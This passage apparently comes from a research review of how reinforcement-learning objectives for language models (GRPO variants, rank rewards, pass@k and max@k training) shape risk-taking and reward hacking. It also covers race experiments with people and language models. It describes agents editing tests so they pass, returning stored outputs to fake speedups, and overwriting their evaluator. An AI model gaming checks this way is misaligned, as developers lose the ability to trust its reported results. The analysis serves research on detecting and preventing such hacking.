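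Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the direction of the expected update. ∇ log π(y | x) averages to zero over samples from the policy, because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1, so subtracting a number that is independent of the sample has no effect on average. The other samples' scores are independent in this way. The group mean also includes the sample's own score, but this only multiplies the expected update by (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of samples in the group. Developers subtract the mean to make updates less noisy, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

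So over many groups, Dr. GRPO raises the policy's average score, as training on raw scores would. Honest work becomes less likely because hacks score higher on average, and this would happen even if no group contained both.

Dividing by s invalidates this argument, because s depends on the sample's own score. Vojnovic and Yun show the extreme case, a group of two. The sample with the higher score has an advantage of +1 and the other has −1, whatever the margin, so the policy learns only which sample scored higher.

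In a made-up example, a policy has two possible outputs. The safe one always scores 0.5. The other is a gamble that scores 0.6 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.36, but it beats the safe output 60% of the time. The table shows where training would settle if the policy started with a mixture of both and there were no drift penalty.

| Training method | Final share of gambles | Average score |
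|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted, no division, any group size | 0% | 0.50 |
| With division, groups of eight | about 20% | 0.47 |
| With division, groups of two | 100% | 0.36 |

In a group of eight with one gamble and seven safe samples, the division gives the gamble an advantage of 2.65 when it wins and −2.65 when it loses. The average is +0.53, so training makes a rare gamble more common. Without the division, the advantages are 0.09 and −0.44, which average −0.12. As gambles become more common, more groups contain several of them, and the size of the losses begins to affect the average advantage again. Vojnovic and Yun find that in very large groups, the division amounts to scaling by a constant for each prompt, so the average score determines whether gambles become more common.

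Training on pairs favours outputs that usually win by a little and occasionally lose badly, but it doesn't favour every kind of risk. A long shot that scores 1.0 with probability 0.4 and 0.4 otherwise averages 0.64, which is better than the safe output, but training on pairs would eliminate it because it loses 60% of the time. Training neither encourages nor discourages a gamble with even odds of winning.

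Suppose a hack outscores honest work unless the scorer catches it, and then scores lowest. In groups of two, if advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, training reinforces the hack on average whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. A heavier penalty makes no difference, because the losing sample's advantage is −1 however low its score. Under Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, a large enough penalty would deter the hack even if the scorer seldom caught it.

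### When one sample's reward depends on the others

Some rewards depend on the whole group by design. A developer may want varied answers and give each sample a bonus for differing from the rest, or may want the group to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. In these cases each sample affects the other samples' rewards, so subtracting the mean of those rewards changes what the policy learns.

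Gao, Shi and colleagues work out the change exactly for GRPO without division. They assume independent samples and a reward that treats all the other members of the group alike. Let own(y) be the reward that an output y can expect for itself, and let ext(y) be the total reward that the other K − 1 samples can expect when y is in their group. The expected update is proportional to the average of

(own(y) + α · ext(y)) · ∇ log π(y | x), with α = −1/(K − 1).

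The proof takes three steps:

1. Apart from a constant factor, a sample's advantage is its own reward minus the mean reward of the others.
2. Multiply this by ∇ log π(y | x) and average over groups in which the sample is y. The first part gives own(y), and the second gives −ext(y)/(K − 1).
3. If the others' rewards do not depend on y, ext(y) is a constant and averages out, as in the ordinary case. If they do depend on y, it stays.

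To raise the group's total reward, the update would need α = +1, so that an output gets credit for helping the others. GRPO penalizes that help, because it in effect scores each sample by its reward minus the mean of the others' rewards. These scores add up to zero, so the group is a zero-sum tournament. This creates the incentive for spite, because an output gains by lowering the others' rewards. The weight on each other sample's reward shrinks toward zero in larger groups but never becomes positive.

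Diversity bonuses lose the most weight in small groups. If two samples differ, both receive the same bonus, which cancels when GRPO compares them. A bonus based on pairs keeps none of its proper weight in a group of K = 2 samples, a third at K = 4 and three-sevenths at K = 8.

The proposed correction, Team-GRPO, credits each sample with what it adds to the group:

Aₖ = R(group) − K/(K − 1) · R(group without sample k),

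where R is the total reward, recalculated as if the remaining samples were the whole group. For rewards based on pairs this needs no extra model calls. With only two samples, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so the method replaces the second term with an estimate from the other sample and the rest of the batch.

Gao, Shi and colleagues tested both methods on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from people in different countries. They prompted Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. An answer earned more reward if it was common in that country and less if it repeated another sample's answer. A policy that maximized the group's total reward would reproduce the national distribution. The table shows the squared distance from that distribution on 510 questions not used in training. Before training, the distance was 0.20.

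| Error after 200 training steps | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

At K = 2, the penalty for repetition cancels and only the bonus for common answers remains. GRPO therefore trained the model to give the most popular answer almost every time. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its samples gave the same answer. Dividing by the standard deviation left the error about the same, at 0.51. Without a baseline that depended on the group, the error was 0.13, so the group baseline caused the higher error here.

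The researchers derived these outcomes before running the experiment, which makes the result more convincing than if they had explained it afterwards. The experiment shows that a group-dependent reward can train a policy away from its stated goal. But it measures diversity rather than hacking, so it doesn't show whether the samples learn to cheat or to sabotage each other.

A second experiment also shows that quality scores can mislead. After GRPO training with K = 2 on open-ended prompts, the average quality of a single answer rose from 7.6 to 9.0, but the number of distinct answers in ten samples fell from 4.3 to 2.7. A developer who looked only at single answers would have seen the improvement and missed the loss of variety. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model answered 23 in seven of ten samples.

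### Rewards that are ranks by design

Some methods make the contest explicit by training on ranks. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep GRPO's procedure but ignore the size of the scores. The best of K samples gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them:

Aᵢ = 2 − 4 · (rank of sample i − 1) / (K − 1).

For eight samples, the advantages run from 2.00, 1.43 and 0.86 down to −2.00.

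Using ranks limits how much a hack changes the other samples' advantages. In the earlier case, a hack cut the best honest sample's advantage from 2.65 to −0.11. With ranks, that sample drops from first to second, and its advantage falls only from 2.00 to 1.43.

Evenly spaced ranks have the drawback of being equivalent to averaging the results of all the pairwise contests. A sample's advantage is the difference between its wins and losses against the rest of the group, multiplied by 2/(K − 1). The gamble that beats a sure 0.5 in 60% of pairs would therefore replace it at every group size (if ties are broken at random), whereas standard GRPO in groups of eight would limit the gamble to about a fifth of samples. Heavier penalties for detected hacks also have no effect, since the worst rank is always worth −2.

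Other methods rank samples using a language model that compares them directly. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. Its judge compares two runs at a time, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first, and also assesses the agent's reasoning and use of tools. Comparing every pair of eight samples would take 28 comparisons, so to reduce the number, *ArenaRL* first compares each sample with one reference run, uses the results to seed a knockout bracket, and ranks samples by how far they get. The seeding makes it less likely that two strong samples meet in the first round.

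*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores samples through repeated knockout tournaments with random draws. A judge picks the winners of each small contest, and each winner gets a point and advances. GRPO then trains on each sample's total points, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The shape of the bracket affects the incentive to take risks. With eight samples in head-to-head contests and a consistent judge, the champion gets 3 points, the runner-up 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four none. An output that is equally likely to be the best or the worst of the eight has an expected score of 1.5, against an average of 0.875, so the bracket favors its wide spread. If scores were evenly spaced by rank, the same output would have an expected advantage of zero. Yang and colleagues also tried contests of four with two winners, stopping when two samples remained.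 In that format the top two get 2 points each and the next two get 1 each, so the same output has an expected score of 1, against an average of 0.75. The incentive to take risks is weaker because the points are less unequal, as in the economic contests.

Win rates are group-dependent rewards, so the tournament theorem applies to them. Their total is fixed, because every win is another sample's loss. Gao, Shi and colleagues show that GRPO multiplies the weight of such a reward by K/(K − 1), which they call harmless on its own. The multiplier doesn't change the direction of the update, but the problem of gambles that win often and lose badly remains, because it comes from the reward. Team-GRPO doesn't solve this problem either. It credits samples only for raising the group's total reward, and a total win rate cannot rise, so the model would on average learn nothing.

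### The case for ranks, and what it leaves untested

The main argument for using ranks is that judges are better at comparing answers than at grading them one at a time. Choi and colleagues base this argument on the fact that most reward models are trained on pairs of answers. Yang and colleagues add that a judge may not apply the same scale to different questions or at different stages of training.

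Scores also bunch together as a policy improves. Zhang and colleagues describe groups in which all the scores fall between about 0.8 and 0.9, while repeated scoring of the same run varies by a similar amount. Dividing by this small spread then turns the judge's random errors into advantages as large as those that real differences in quality would produce. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), rewards varied less over repeated judgements when a judge ranked a group's correct answers together (variance 0.016) than when it scored each answer separately (0.026).

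A judge can be consistent without being accurate, though. For example, one that always prefers the longer report gives very stable rankings. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, warns that any pair ranked in the wrong order pushes GRPO in the wrong direction, so the results of training on ranks depend heavily on the remaining ranking errors.

GOPO's measured gains in quality over GRPO are real but hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on tasks such as summarization and chat, with eight samples per prompt. With GPT-5 as the judge, GOPO's answers beat GRPO's in most comparisons at the same training step, usually with a win rate between 50% and 60%. GOPO also reached GRPO's best reward on held-out prompts in about half the steps. Part of that speed may come from larger updates. With eight samples, the average squared advantage is 1.71 for GOPO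 and 1 for GRPO, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that GOPO moves away from the original model faster.

Yang and colleagues report that Tournament-GRPO scored at best 55.1 on a benchmark of long research reports, compared with 50.7 for the best other method. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly with a single run per setting. The same judge model supplied both the rewards and the main evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge could score well on both. Results also varied unevenly with the number of repeats per group. After the first pass through the data, head-to-head brackets scored 52.3 with three repeats but 46.3 with four.

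One result in that study might reflect reward hacking. A model trained with GRPO on a single absolute score per report improved from 32.1 before training to 38.6 after one pass, then fell back to 32.1 after the second. Yang and colleagues argue that absolute scores encourage hacking because the policy can satisfy the easy or stylistic criteria and neglect the rest. But a single run could also decline because training was unstable, and one of the tournament settings fell from 52.3 to 47.8 over the same period. These scores do not measure how many reports contained a hack.

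The main results for GOPO, ArenaRL and Tournament-GRPO are quality scores and win rates. A convincing hack counts as a good answer on both measures, so these results can't establish whether ranks increase or reduce hacking. The arithmetic above suggests that the effect depends on the hack. Ranks should help against a hack that rarely appears but gets a very high score, because they cap its advantage and limit its effect on the honest samples in its group. They should do worse against a hack that wins slightly more often than it fails, however bad the failures are.

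Ranks also make hacking harder to notice during training. When rewards are raw scores, a developer can watch the average rise and check whether scores on a stricter test rise too. With eight ranked samples, the average rank is always 4.5, even if every sample hacks. Yang and colleagues say they cannot tell from their tournament reward whether training has converged, and they rely on a separate evaluation. For the same reason, a developer who wants to detect hacking needs a measure that isn't relative to the group, such as scores on hidden tests.

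*STAR-GRPO* builds a measure of reward reliability into training and tests it on reward hacking. The method assesses each sample in two ways and treats disagreement as a sign that the reward is unreliable. Unreliable rewards have less influence on the group's baseline, and groups with many of them produce smaller updates. In one experiment, this stopped a runaway rise in the exploitable score while the trusted score improved. In another, on medical reasoning, it improved quality as measured by an independent judge and reduced overclaiming, even though the reward was still the faulty proxy. The method relies on the two assessments having different flaws, because if a hack exploited both, its reward would look reliable.

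## Training a model to do well on its best of k attempts

A developer who plans to run a model k times and keep the best result can train it to maximize either *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k samples passes, or *max@k*, the expected highest reward among k samples. Max@k encourages risk-taking because only the highest reward counts, however badly the other samples did. Pass@k shifts training towards prompts that the model rarely solves, where a hack may be the easiest way to pass. In experiments on maths and coding, these objectives usually improve the best of several attempts and sometimes make single attempts worse. No published study appears to have measured whether they increase reward hacking.

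### Why max@k favours gambles

Let M be the highest reward among the other k − 1 samples. A sample with reward r brings the group's result to max(r, M), so it adds

max(r, M) − M.

This is zero for any reward below M and rises point for point above it. Losing badly therefore costs no more than losing narrowly.

Suppose M, the best score among the other k − 1 attempts, is 0.7. Adding a sample that always scores 0.6 leaves the best score at 0.7. Adding a gamble that scores 1.0 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise raises the expected best score to 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, even though the gamble's mean score is 0.3, half that of the safe sample.

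M also depends on the policy, so the gain from gambling shrinks as more samples gamble. If the policy can only choose between the sure 0.6 and this gamble, the following mixtures give the highest expected best score.

| k used in training | Share of gambles | Average score of one sample | Expected best of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 73% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
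| 8 | 88% | 0.34 | 0.95 |

If a developer trains a model to do well on its best of 8 attempts (k = 8) but later runs it only once, it gets little more than half the score it could have. Training on pairs with standard GRPO would eliminate this gamble.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) illustrates the effect with a policy that draws a number x from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 and learns only the mean. The reward is x² up to x = 1 and zero beyond it. As k grows, the best mean moves closer to 1. By calculation, about 8% of samples from the best policy for k = 1 land above 1, compared with more than a third for k = 8.

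Training on the best of k scores also makes penalties for cheating much less effective. Suppose that honest work scores 0.7, an undetected hack scores 1.0, and a detected hack scores −10. If the scorer detects 90% of hacks, a hack averages −8.9, and training on the average score would eliminate hacking. But the expected best score among eight samples is highest when 46% of samples hack, because one honest sample keeps the maximum at 0.7 or above, however many of the others are detected hacks. To keep the penalty effective, the developer would have to take the maximum first and then deduct the penalty for each detected hack.

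### Why pass@k favours hard prompts

When each sample simply passes or fails, a passing sample matters only if the other k − 1 all fail. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times as much. This factor is the weight that training gives to the prompt. At k = 8 it is 0.06 for p = 0.5 and 7.5 for p = 0.01. Only prompts that the model solves less than 26% of the time get more weight than they would in ordinary training.

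Within a single prompt, pass@k gives the model no incentive to take risks. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) stress in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that the pass@k update for any one prompt points in the same direction as the ordinary update and differs only in size. The change in behaviour comes from combining the updates from different prompts.

Pass@k could encourage hacking because the prompts it weights most heavily include some that the model may be able to pass only by hacking. Suppose honest work passes 50% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the other half, and another 1% of samples on every prompt pass by hacking. Hacks then receive 4% of the credit given to passing samples in ordinary training and 42% with pass@8.

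The effect could be large even if the hack seldom works. Suppose that honest work always solves nine tasks in ten, but only a hack can pass the tenth. The hack fails on the other nine, and the model cannot tell the tasks apart. The best policy for pass@1 never hacks and passes 90% of tasks. The best policy for pass@8 hacks in 42% of its samples. At least one of its eight attempts passes on 99.8% of tasks, but a single attempt passes only 56% of the time.

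These calculations show what behavior the objectives reward. Whether real training produces that behavior also depends on what the model samples and how it generalizes.

### Giving credit to the right samples

The simplest way to train for max@k is to give every sample in a group of k the group's highest score. In the group of eight attempts at a date bug, attempt H, which crashed the test program, would get the same credit as F, which passed all 40 tests. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this *hitchhiking*. This undeserved credit cancels out over many groups, but it makes the updates noisier, so the model learns more slowly.

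Zhang and colleagues propose Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization (RSPO), which credits a sample only for how much it raises the best score in a group. The developer draws n samples, where n is at least k, and considers every possible group of k. In each group, only the highest-scoring sample earns credit, equal to its lead over the next best. Walder and Karkhanis derived their estimator separately, but the version they use to train language models gives samples the same weights.

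Applied to the eight attempts, the method divides the credit as follows.

| Attempt | Tests passed | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (edited the tests) | 40 | 19% | 57% | 100% |
| D (fixed the bug) | 39 | 18% | 28% | 0% |
| C (partial patch) | 38 | 16% | 11% | 0% |
| A and B (partial patches) | 37 | 15% each | 2.5% each | 0% |
| E (gave up) | 34 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| G (failed rewrite) | 11 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
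| H (crashed the tests) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The k − 1 lowest-scoring samples always get zero credit. At k = 4, the agent that broke the library's other features gets no less credit than the one that changed nothing. At k = 8, all the credit goes to the hack and none to the real fix, which passed one fewer test.

For pass-or-fail rewards, a failing sample gets no credit. If c of the n samples pass, each of them gets a weight of

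k · C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With n = 16 and k = 8, a lone success has a weight of 8, while each of eight successes has a weight of about 0.01. If ten or more samples pass, the prompt contributes nothing.

### Between the average and the maximum

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, let the developer choose how much risk to reward. For each prompt, their method maximizes

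(1/β) · log E[exp(β·r)].

When β is close to 0, the objective is close to the average reward. As β grows, it approaches the highest reward available. Between a sure 0.6 and a 30% chance of 1.0, the gamble is better once β exceeds about 2.6. A negative β makes the objective risk-averse and moves it towards the lowest reward.

In practice, the method is GRPO with a different advantage:

Aᵢ = (1/β) · (exp(β·rᵢ) / m − 1),

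where m is the average of exp(β·r) over the group. Bad samples still get negative advantages, which RSPO never gives, but no advantage can fall below −1/β however low the score. Penalties therefore work better than under max@k but have a limited effect. If honest work scores 0.7 and an undetected hack 1.0, a large enough penalty deters the hack at β = 2 when the scorer detects more than 45% of hacks. At β = 8 it would have to detect more than 91%. Jiang and colleagues tried values of 2, 4 and 8 and recommend 2, for reasons of accuracy.

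### What happens to single attempts

The table shows the percentage of problems solved by models trained for several attempts and by models that had ordinary training. Walder and Karkhanis's results are for training with k = 8, and Jiang and colleagues' results are averages over six sets of competition and school maths problems.

| Source | Model and task | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walder and Karkhanis | Gemma2-9B, maths | 22.2 → 20.7 | 37.1 → 42.6 (k = 8) |
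| Walder and Karkhanis | Gemma2-9B, coding | 37.7 → 35.8 | 55.1 → 65.6 (k = 8) |
| Walder and Karkhanis | Llama3.1-8B, coding | 67.4 → 63.6 | 71.1 → 76.8 (k = 8) |
| Walder and Karkhanis | Gemma2-9B, visual puzzles | 2.0 → 26.7 | 8.2 → 44.5 (k = 16) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 21.4 → 21.3 | 37.5 → 42.0 (k = 32) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 26.6 → 28.6 | 45.3 → 48.3 (k = 32) |

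Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with RSPO and tested it on five sets of maths problems. The model generally did best when k was the same in training and testing. RSPO also beat the shared-credit method, which got worse as k increased.

Barakat and colleagues trained a small Qwen maths model for pass@8. Over 500 steps, its pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but its pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. These are averages over five runs, and both changes were well outside the margin of error. They attribute the fall to *prompt interference*, which happens because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that helps on hard prompts can hurt on easy ones. In two other models, updates from the hardest problems did tend to oppose the average improvement in pass@1. That comparison left out problems of medium difficulty, so it may overstate the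 conflict in an ordinary training set.

Training for several attempts does not always reduce performance on single attempts. On the visual puzzles, an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning benchmark, it improved single attempts too, while ordinary training made little progress. Walder and Karkhanis also avoided the loss on maths problems by training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to k = 1.

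The papers differ on how well the max@k weights work. When Jiang and colleagues tried Walder and Karkhanis's method on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it did worse than plain GRPO on both pass@1 (16.7%) and pass@32 (36.6%). They blame the lack of negative advantages, which in their runs quickly made the model's answers less varied. Walder and Karkhanis, however, found that a larger k preserved more variety. The same weights can evidently have opposite effects in different training set-ups, so the objective alone is not enough to predict how a model will behave.

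### The case for rewarding risk

Ramasubramanian (2026) observes in *The Tail and the Judge* that selection can fail because the pool contains nothing worth choosing or because the judge is wrong where it matters. Training for the best of several attempts addresses the first problem, which also limits learning, since a model cannot learn from a success it never samples. On the visual puzzles, Gemma2-9B found a correct answer at least once for 12% of the training tasks under ordinary training and for 84% with k = 8.

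Jiang and colleagues show the mechanism in a problem with 100 possible actions. The policy starts out concentrated on an action worth 0.6, while a distant one is worth 1.0. Ordinary training stays at the first action, but training with β of at least 4 finds the better one. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to exceed reward thresholds at every level. It also reports its largest gains where high rewards were rare or where training tended to settle on a common but mediocre behaviour.

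In some tasks, only the best result matters. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains a model while it searches for a solution, such as a fast program for graphics processors, using an objective close to the maximum reward. If a reliable checker confirms the best result and the developer deletes the rest, a low average wastes only computing time. This is a convincing defence of the training method for maths problems with known answers, though the model may do worse when it gets only one attempt.

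The case for max@k is weaker when attempts have side effects. Under the policy in the first table that is best for k = 8, about five of every eight attempts are failed gambles. On a live server, each failure could do damage, and max@k would give the agent no reason to avoid that damage. The developer would need to penalize the damage separately or use a risk-averse objective.

### When the checker can be fooled

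The search that finds a rare good solution can also find a rare hack. In the problem with 100 actions, training would proceed the same way if the action worth 1.0 were an exploit. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a possible real example. Its agents sometimes reported speedups of more than 1,000 times, and a program could produce false gains by returning stored outputs after its first run while still passing the correctness checks. An objective that rewards the highest score would give most of the credit to such a result.

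The experiments with RSPO, Pass@K Policy Optimization and risk-sensitive GRPO measured correct answers or passed tests, mostly in maths, where a model has few ways to fool the checker, so they neither support nor contradict the inference that these objectives encourage hacking. The closest evidence comes from ordinary training with faulty checkers.

Some of the evidence supports the inference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which the model could overwrite its own evaluator. Hacking succeeded most readily when legitimate reward was scarce, as it is on hard prompts. In another experiment, on arithmetic tasks, models did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. Exploiting such a flaw earns reward less often than answering honestly on prompts where honest answers are usually right, but it would earn reward far more often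 on prompts where they pass 1% of the time, which are the prompts that pass@k emphasizes. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, but does not test, that rewarding only the final answer makes guessing and checking better than giving up.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that when the starting share of hacks was 0.5, the checker accepted more and more answers while fewer were correct. When the starting share was 0.1, acceptance and correctness rose together. In the example with easy and hard prompts, hacks make up half of the passing samples on the hard prompts and only 2% on the easy ones. Pass@k would concentrate training on the hard prompts, where the risk of reinforcing hacks is greater.

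Other evidence suggests that the result depends on which prompts the hack works on. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, hacks made up about 13% of accepted answers. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for every problem, the share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, although the ten runs varied widely and half finished below the starting level. A higher learning rate produced a large increase in all ten. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on problems where the checker rejects a wrong answer makes the model less likely to give that answer on other problems.

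Pass@k would change this balance because it gives almost no weight to prompts the model already solves, so those prompts would do almost nothing to discourage hacks that fail on them. Pass@k should therefore amplify a hack that works on most of the hard prompts, but it could suppress one that fails on most of them more strongly than ordinary training does.

A better checker should help under any of these objectives. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with an AI checker that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time. The checker's rewards stayed close to the panel's throughout training, and the share of newly granted credit that was undeserved did not rise. But that share was already 15–28%, and a max@k objective would give extra weight to any such error that produced a top score.

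Switching back to k = 1 late in training, as Walder and Karkhanis did, should remove gambles that lower the average score. It would not remove a hack that reliably passes, because training with k = 1 also rewards that hack.

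## Whether models that are told they are behind take more risks or cheat

Telling a model that it is behind can change how much risk it takes, but not in a consistent direction. In a simulated race to develop AI, one small language model took more risks when it was last, while another behaved almost the same at every rank. A sentence telling the model what attitude to take toward risk had a far larger effect than its rank. Other experiments pressured models with criticism, threats or a rule that eliminates poor performers. Some of these pressures increased cheating or harmful choices, but none is the same as a low rank. None of these experiments randomly assigned ranks to parallel samples of one model and counted the resulting hacks, so they give only indirect evidence on whether being behind makes a sample cheat.

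### A race in which only the winner pays for risk

The closest test is a game about competing AI companies. In each round, every player chooses Safe development, which moves their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moves it by 1.5. The players choose at the same time and then see each other's choices and progress. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company furthest ahead at the end wins 100 points, and companies tied for first share them.

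Players also earn points in every round. In the two-player version, Unsafe pays 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the opponent does. Its drawback is the risk of a setback, which costs a player all their points from the race. For a player who chose Unsafe in n of T rounds, the chance of a setback is

p_max · n/T,

where p_max is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Only a player who wins or ties for first place faces this risk. A loser keeps the points from the individual rounds, however many of them were Unsafe.

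Whether a risk is worth taking therefore depends on the player's position. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, p_max is 90% and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. One Unsafe choice breaks the tie and raises the expected total to 99 points. A second Unsafe choice adds another 10 percentage points to the risk of a setback and lowers the expected total to 89. But a player who is certain to lose gains 1.4 points from every Unsafe choice and risks nothing.

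So even a player with no hope of winning has a reason to choose Unsafe here, unlike in some contests. The rule is similar to a developer's checking only the winning attempt for edited tests, in which case an agent that expected to lose would risk nothing by editing them.

### How people responded to being behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on 340 people who completed the two-player race online for money. The researchers' main preregistered predictions were that people would choose Safe more often when p_max was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict Unsafe choices.

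Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk. Participants in a third group, which the researchers added later with a p_max of 10%, chose it 64% of the time.

The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that Unsafe choices depended on the opponent's last choice and on the gap between the players. They chose this analysis after their predictions had failed, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction.

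Their regression estimates how the odds of an Unsafe choice change with each step of lead, depending on what both players did in the previous round. The table converts these estimates into probabilities for a player who would choose Unsafe half the time when tied.

| Previous round: player, opponent | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind | When one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 57% | 43% |
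| Safe, Unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Unsafe, Safe | 46% | 54% |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 45% | 55% |

Only the first row clearly supports the study's title, and that estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048). It is no longer significant if the regression leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). In the last two rows, the players who are ahead choose Unsafe more often. A simpler regression, with one effect of position for all players, also shows slightly more Unsafe play among those ahead, but the difference is not significant at the 5% level. The claim that falling behind increases Unsafe play is therefore too broad. It fits players who have just chosen Safe, especially if their opponent did too.

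There may still be a wider effect that doesn't show in these numbers. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so players who often choose Unsafe tend to be ahead. This makes leaders look more risk-seeking than they would from the effect of their position alone. A later reanalysis of the same data found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

The opponent's behaviour predicted Unsafe choices better than position did. If a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent would raise that to about 65%. This complicates any claim about rank, because a player can be behind only if a rival has chosen Unsafe more often. Apparent fear of losing may therefore be partly imitation or retaliation.

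### How language models responded in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the race with seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Both researchers from the human study worked on this one too. Each model played against copies of itself, and the prompt at every turn described the state of the race and the previous round's choices.

In the first five rounds of two-player races, the models' share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people.

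Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict these choices from five facts, including the gap between the players. The gap accounted for 44% of the predictive weight for GPT-5-nano, 33% for GPT-5.4-nano, 4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for Claude Opus 5. These shares do not show the direction of the relationship or whether the gap influenced the choices.

The result for Claude Opus 5 is weak evidence about how it would react to being behind. It chose Unsafe almost every time when p_max was low and almost never when p_max was high. When two copies behave this similarly, one rarely falls far behind the other. The same could happen with parallel samples of one model on an easy task.

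Rates by position are available for two of the models, both from OpenAI, in races with three to five players. Leaders include players tied for first, but a player counts as last only if nobody shares that place. In some races, the prompt also gave the company's executive one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very bold, which the table groups in pairs.

| Model and attitude in the prompt | Leader | Middle | Last |
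|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, none stated | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, bold | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, none stated | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, cautious | 3.3% | 1.5% | 0% (9 decisions) |
| GPT-5.4-nano, medium | 95.7% | 88.6% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, bold | 99.3% | 100% (4 decisions) | 100% (18 decisions) |

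With no stated attitude, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 13 percentage points more often in last place than in the lead, as contest theory predicts for players who are behind. With the medium and bold attitudes, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead than in last place. GPT-5.4-nano's behaviour barely changed with rank in most conditions, partly because it chose Unsafe almost always or almost never.

Pham and colleagues warn that the reversal does not prove that being ahead makes a bold agent bolder, because the same bias as in the human data could produce the reversal.

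That bias works against the pattern in the first row, where the leaders are more cautious, so it cannot explain that row. All players start level, which counts as leading, and nobody can be last until a rival has chosen Unsafe. Decisions made in last place therefore come later in the race on average, and after more Unsafe play by others. The round number carried a third of the predictive weight for GPT-5-nano in two-player races, so some of the 13-point difference could be an effect of time. The paper's intervals are also too narrow, because they are as wide as one would expect if decisions were independent, but decisions within a race affect one another.

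The effect of the stated attitude to risk was much larger than any effect of rank. In seven models that played with all six levels of this attitude (five from the main group and two others), moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points. For people, the measured taste for risk had almost no relation to their choices, though the comparison is loose because only the models received an instruction. The results suggest that a developer who wants careful work from a model would get further by asking for it than by withholding the model's rank.

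The number of rivals had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in races with three, four and five players, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Theory predicts more risk-taking when there are more competitors, but these races are a poor test of that because the payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players.

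### Whether a model knows where it stands

A model can respond to its rank only if it keeps track of the contest. Pham and colleagues tested whether a model does so with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old open model that was not one of the seven models.

| Question about the race | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Points from one round | 100% |
| Rules of the game | 97.4% |
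| Final result | 53.3% |
| Current state | 37.0% |
| State after the next move | 22.2% |
| Expected payoff | 16.7% |

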